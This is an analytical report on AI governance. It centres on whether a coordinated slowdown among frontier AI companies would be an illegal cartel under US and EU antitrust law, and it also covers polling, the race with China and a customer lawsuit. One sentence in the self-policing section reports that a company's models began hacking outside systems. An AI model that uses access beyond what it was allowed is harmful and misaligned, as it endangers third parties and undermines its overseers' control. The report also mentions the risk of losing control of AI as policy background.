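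None of these questions included a trade-off. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a particular ban, or refuse to give up a useful product. A Fox News poll of registered voters came closer to the real choice. In it, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage the risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, which 2 in 10 preferred (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The word "careful" is easy to agree with, though, and the question left out what careful development would involve.

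Public concern has not given either party much reason to act. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent thought neither could do a good job. About 8 in 10 thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China, which some politicians cite as the reason not to slow down.

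### Capture, China and self-policing

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because leading companies can afford audits and evaluators more easily than newcomers can, and may like rules that make them harder to catch. But some of the plan's details fit this explanation badly. Companies that want convenient rules usually ask Congress to override stricter state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A waiting period would also hurt the company with the best model most, because that company gains most from using its model in research.

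The objection about China is stronger. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China did not slow down, a six-week delay by every American company would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. On Lifland's figures, the 60- to 90-day wait could eventually use up more than half of a six-month lead. Anyone who thinks the lead is essential therefore has reason to reject long unilateral slowdowns, though not short ones.

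One reply is that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to distil. But by the DeepSeek researchers' estimate, losing distillation entirely would set them back only a few months. Mowshowitz relies more on another reply, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills on chip exports and chip security to hold China back.

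Lifland thinks all this misses the main problem, because a safe route to superintelligence would take many years and the American lead is far shorter. He therefore thinks the US should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. They therefore disagree mostly about how long researchers will take to learn to control very capable AI. The US could gain much of the necessary time alone if Amodei is right, but would need an agreement with China if Lifland is right.

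Whether one company should stop depends on the same kind of estimate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the example of a company that believes AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if it stays in the lead, and a 60 per cent chance if a less careful rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, even though a 20 per cent chance of disaster would be appalling. But every company can make this argument about its rivals, and they cannot all be the most careful.

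Self-policing is harder to defend. On the day OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, The New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The money at stake also makes restraint difficult. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic explained how it could become worth more than $2 trillion, but warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so its managers must now explain each delay to shareholders.

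Supporters of the voluntary steps can fairly answer that companies took them when no law required it, and that a later law could copy whatever worked. But one company's voluntary steps cannot slow down its competitors. Amodei's plan for doing so depends on rival companies agreeing to limit how fast they improve their products, and he acknowledges that some forms of such an agreement would be legally difficult without government support.

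## Whether a joint slowdown is an illegal cartel

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim the companies illegally agreed to hold back their products. If such an agreement is illegal, American companies cannot use a private pact to slow AI, even if one would work.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

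Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels since 1890, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove that rivals agreed, and that their agreement restrains trade unreasonably. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal *per se*, which means that good intentions or good results are no defense. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

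An agreement to restrict output usually belongs in the first group, because scarcity raises prices much as price-fixing does. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts "ordinarily" condemn such agreements without hearing a justification. AI companies that agree not to train or release better models are agreeing not to supply a product. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Felstead calls this rule a key barrier to coordinating on safety.

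AI companies could also base a defence on the NCAA case. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could sell to television. The Court applied the more lenient test, the rule of reason, because teams cannot play one another without agreeing on some rules. AI companies could similarly argue that customers will not trust powerful AI without shared limits. But they already sell a great deal of AI without such limits, and the NCAA lost even under the rule of reason.

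### Why safety did not save the engineers

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is beneficial, so a defendant can argue that its agreement helps competition but not that competition itself is harmful.

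This is awkward for AI companies, because the usual argument for a joint slowdown is that competition makes developers careless. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of unnamed antitrust experts. One thought the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety gains against lost competition at all. A company might do better to argue that safety is part of a product's quality, which companies compete on. It would still have to explain why customers could not get that quality from competing developers.

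### Why a workable pause is easy to prosecute

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a detailed design for a pause. Under this design, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and pauses work on similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models, and nobody publishes related research. The developers then investigate the danger and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

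Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the scheme under American law.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |
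| Common auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when any model fails | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

The common auditor helps because an independent test leaves the companies less discretion. Felstead suggests that such an auditor might count as a standard-setting body, which American law already judges under the rule of reason. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so the separate contracts would act much like a joint contract.

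Felstead's main point is that the features that make a pause effective also help prove that an agreement exists. A written commitment shows that the companies agreed, and a duty to notify the others shows that they coordinated. Inspection reports record what each company promised and did, and penalties show that the promises were meant to bind. Economic theory suggests that rivals need most of these features to stop one another from cheating. Companies therefore have to choose between a loose understanding, which is weak but probably lawful, and a firm agreement, which is probably illegal. They could keep a firm agreement secret, as price-fixers do, but then they could not invite outside inspectors.

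Illegality would also weaken a pause that companies had already agreed on. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so the other companies would have little chance of winning a lawsuit against one that resumed training early. Staying in the pause would carry more legal risk, because customers and other private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue, even when the federal government decides not to. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court would deter companies even if they might eventually win.

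Fear of antitrust law may already be discouraging cooperation much milder than a joint slowdown. Just Security gives the example of American developers who failed to organise a joint response to rivals distilling their models, although stopping the distillation would have helped them all commercially.

### The customers' lawsuit

The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as users in Florida and California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they say the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made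 Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges the coordination began to take shape months earlier. The plaintiffs say they were harmed because slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

The plaintiffs object to rival companies deciding among themselves how fast to develop AI. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety, so the plaintiffs are not asking the court to declare AI safe.

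*Buist v. Anthropic* was at an early stage when Levine (2026) last reported on it in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. As of 3 October, the court had not certified a class, the step that would let the four plaintiffs sue on behalf of other subscribers.

The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to prove that the companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that showing that telephone companies had all stayed out of one another's territories was not enough, since each might have decided this alone. The AI plaintiffs have somewhat better evidence, because the executives publicly endorsed the same proposal within hours. But the executives who replied to Amodei did not say what their companies would delay, or for how long. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer followed accidents, which gave each company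 its own reason to stop.

The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. They sued within a week of the essay, and nobody has yet measured a slowdown in AI. Their case would be much stronger if the companies carried out Amodei's plan by signing an agreement with numerical limits.

### Whether companies need a waiver to begin

Amodei anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety rules but did not think companies needed to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

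Altman is probably right about the first steps. A company can let outside evaluators into its offices without any rival's agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and several large developers share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

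Amodei also wants companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and a waiver that protected only their conversations would not clearly protect the resulting agreement. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is a much larger request than the one in Amodei's essay.

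### Lawful ways to slow down

A company that independently decides to slow down runs little antitrust risk, but its rivals can overtake it. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that genuine lobbying does not violate the Sherman Act, even if the law would reduce competition. The AI companies could therefore ask Congress to impose a waiting period that they could not safely impose on one another by contract.

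Companies can get some reassurance from government agencies before they act. The Justice Department issues *business review letters*, which say whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues similar advisory opinions. ProMarket notes that the department quickly approved cooperation among medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. But those suppliers wanted to produce and distribute more protective equipment and medicine, and AI companies would be asking to produce less. Just Security notes that the process often takes months. A favourable letter also does not rule out a later prosecution or stop customers and state governments from suing.

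The two agencies could instead publish general guidance. In 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new ones. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts preferred guidance to an exemption. One warned that industries have a long history of adopting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The two requests can be consistent, because companies could slow down under a temporary agreement until a law took effect. But an exemption might make companies less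 eager for the law.

### What an exemption would allow

In 2015 Congress passed a narrow antitrust exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats, according to Roll Call. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would go much further. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI to reduce certain serious risks, including weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, people losing control of an AI, and AI that improves itself in ways that could cause such harms.

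The companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand of the specific risk and the proposed restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that safety was their "exclusive purpose", with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other. That could be difficult for a company that also saved a lot of money by postponing a training run. The exemption is only a defence, so a company might have to fight an expensive lawsuit before benefiting from it.

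Job losses are not among the listed risks, so companies would get no exemption for slowing AI to protect human workers, though they might get one for slowing it to keep AI under control.

The bill also lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a pause that is reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. A pause could increase them if the most careful companies stopped and a less careful one took the lead. Judges would then have to predict who would build advanced AI first, which experts disagree about.

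The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Sen. Adam Schiff's office lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation among the practices the bill would not protect. In the bill's text, however, that list restricts only the sharing of information and assistance. Agreements to delay AI must instead meet the exclusive-purpose test, which may exclude most of the same abuses but leaves more for a court to decide. The bill would also keep the companies' notices secret, so the public might not know what they had agreed to delay.

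A similar proposal by Representative Bob Latta, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gives companies less certainty because the attorney general or the FTC could remove the protection by determining that companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. In mid-November the Chamber of Commerce's experts were still debating whether Congress should create one.

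Google supports the Schiff and Banks bill. In a statement published by Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026), Google praises sharing threat intelligence and working on common standards but does not mention delaying AI. A company's support for the bill is therefore weak evidence that it wants to slow down.

A law that requires developers to stop at a certain level of danger would avoid most of these problems. Companies that obey it would not be conspiring, and it would also bind companies that never wanted to cooperate. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private pact among companies but hardly affects a ban or treaty that governments put into law. Felstead considers a legal requirement to stop the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

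### European law

An American exemption would not protect companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint slowdown fits that description closely. The European Commission has found that three German car groups broke this rule by agreeing not to compete on cleaner exhaust. Article 101 also covers *concerted practices*, in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement, so a loose understanding may be riskier in Europe than in the United States.

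European law has an exception for agreements that improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, as long as they give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only necessary restrictions and leave substantial competition. Under the Commission's 2023 rules on joint research, which Felstead quotes, consumers are expected to benefit from better products and quicker launches. A pause would delay launches, so those rules give it little support.

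A better precedent is the Commission's 1999 decision to allow washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. The Commission counted the environmental benefit to society as well as buyers' savings on electricity. AI companies could similarly argue that a pause would benefit their users, who would be among the victims of a catastrophe. But a pause would withhold the best products, whereas the washing-machine makers withdrew only their least efficient ones, and the benefit of a pause would be much harder to measure.

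### Whether a safety slowdown is a cartel in substance

Members of an ordinary cartel profit by restricting supply, which raises prices for their customers. In a safety slowdown, developers could instead give up sales of better models while everybody faces less danger. They would then have no commercial reason to prolong the slowdown, and a court would have less reason to suspect them.

Whether developers would lose money from a joint pause depends on whether new models would bring in new business or only keep existing customers. Suppose a company plans to spend $20 billion developing its next model. If the model would only stop customers from leaving for a rival, a joint pause lets the company keep those customers and save the $20 billion. If the model would bring in another $40 billion of business, the pause leaves the company $20 billion worse off. AI companies' huge investments suggest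 that they expect new business on that scale, but a company that was short of money or falling behind might still welcome a pause.

Whether a slowdown raises prices also depends on what it limits. A pause in training leaves existing models on sale, so customers can still buy as much as before. A limit on chips or data centres could make AI scarce and raise its price, which would benefit whoever already owned the machines. However, limits on hardware are also the easiest for inspectors to check. A government could tax the extra profit from such a limit, but companies that agreed to one privately would keep it.

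The engineers' case differs from a pause in two ways. First, their society banned price competition on every project, including simple ones, whereas Alaga and Schuett's pause begins only when a model fails a test and ends when developers have dealt with the danger. Second, clients and building inspectors could reject a bad design, whereas customers can't protect the public by refusing to buy a dangerous AI if its developer has already lost control of it. Felstead accepts that frontier AI may be "different in kind" because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. But he doubts that courts would accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry.

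Courts have good reason to be cautious. If the danger is small, a slowdown deprives customers of better products and delays useful research. A judge has no reliable way to tell how large the danger is. The companies know more, but they also have the most money at stake. They might choose tests that their rivals fail, or end the pause when it suits the leading company. The American carmakers in the 1969 case had also presented their cooperation as a way to solve a public problem.

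A pause is easier to defend if it doesn't protect its members from newcomers. Leading companies give up part of their lead if they stop at their present level and leave everyone else free to catch up, but they keep it if they persuade the government to stop newcomers short of that level. A cartel would choose to have newcomers stopped, though this may also be safer, since every extra developer at the frontier could cause an accident.
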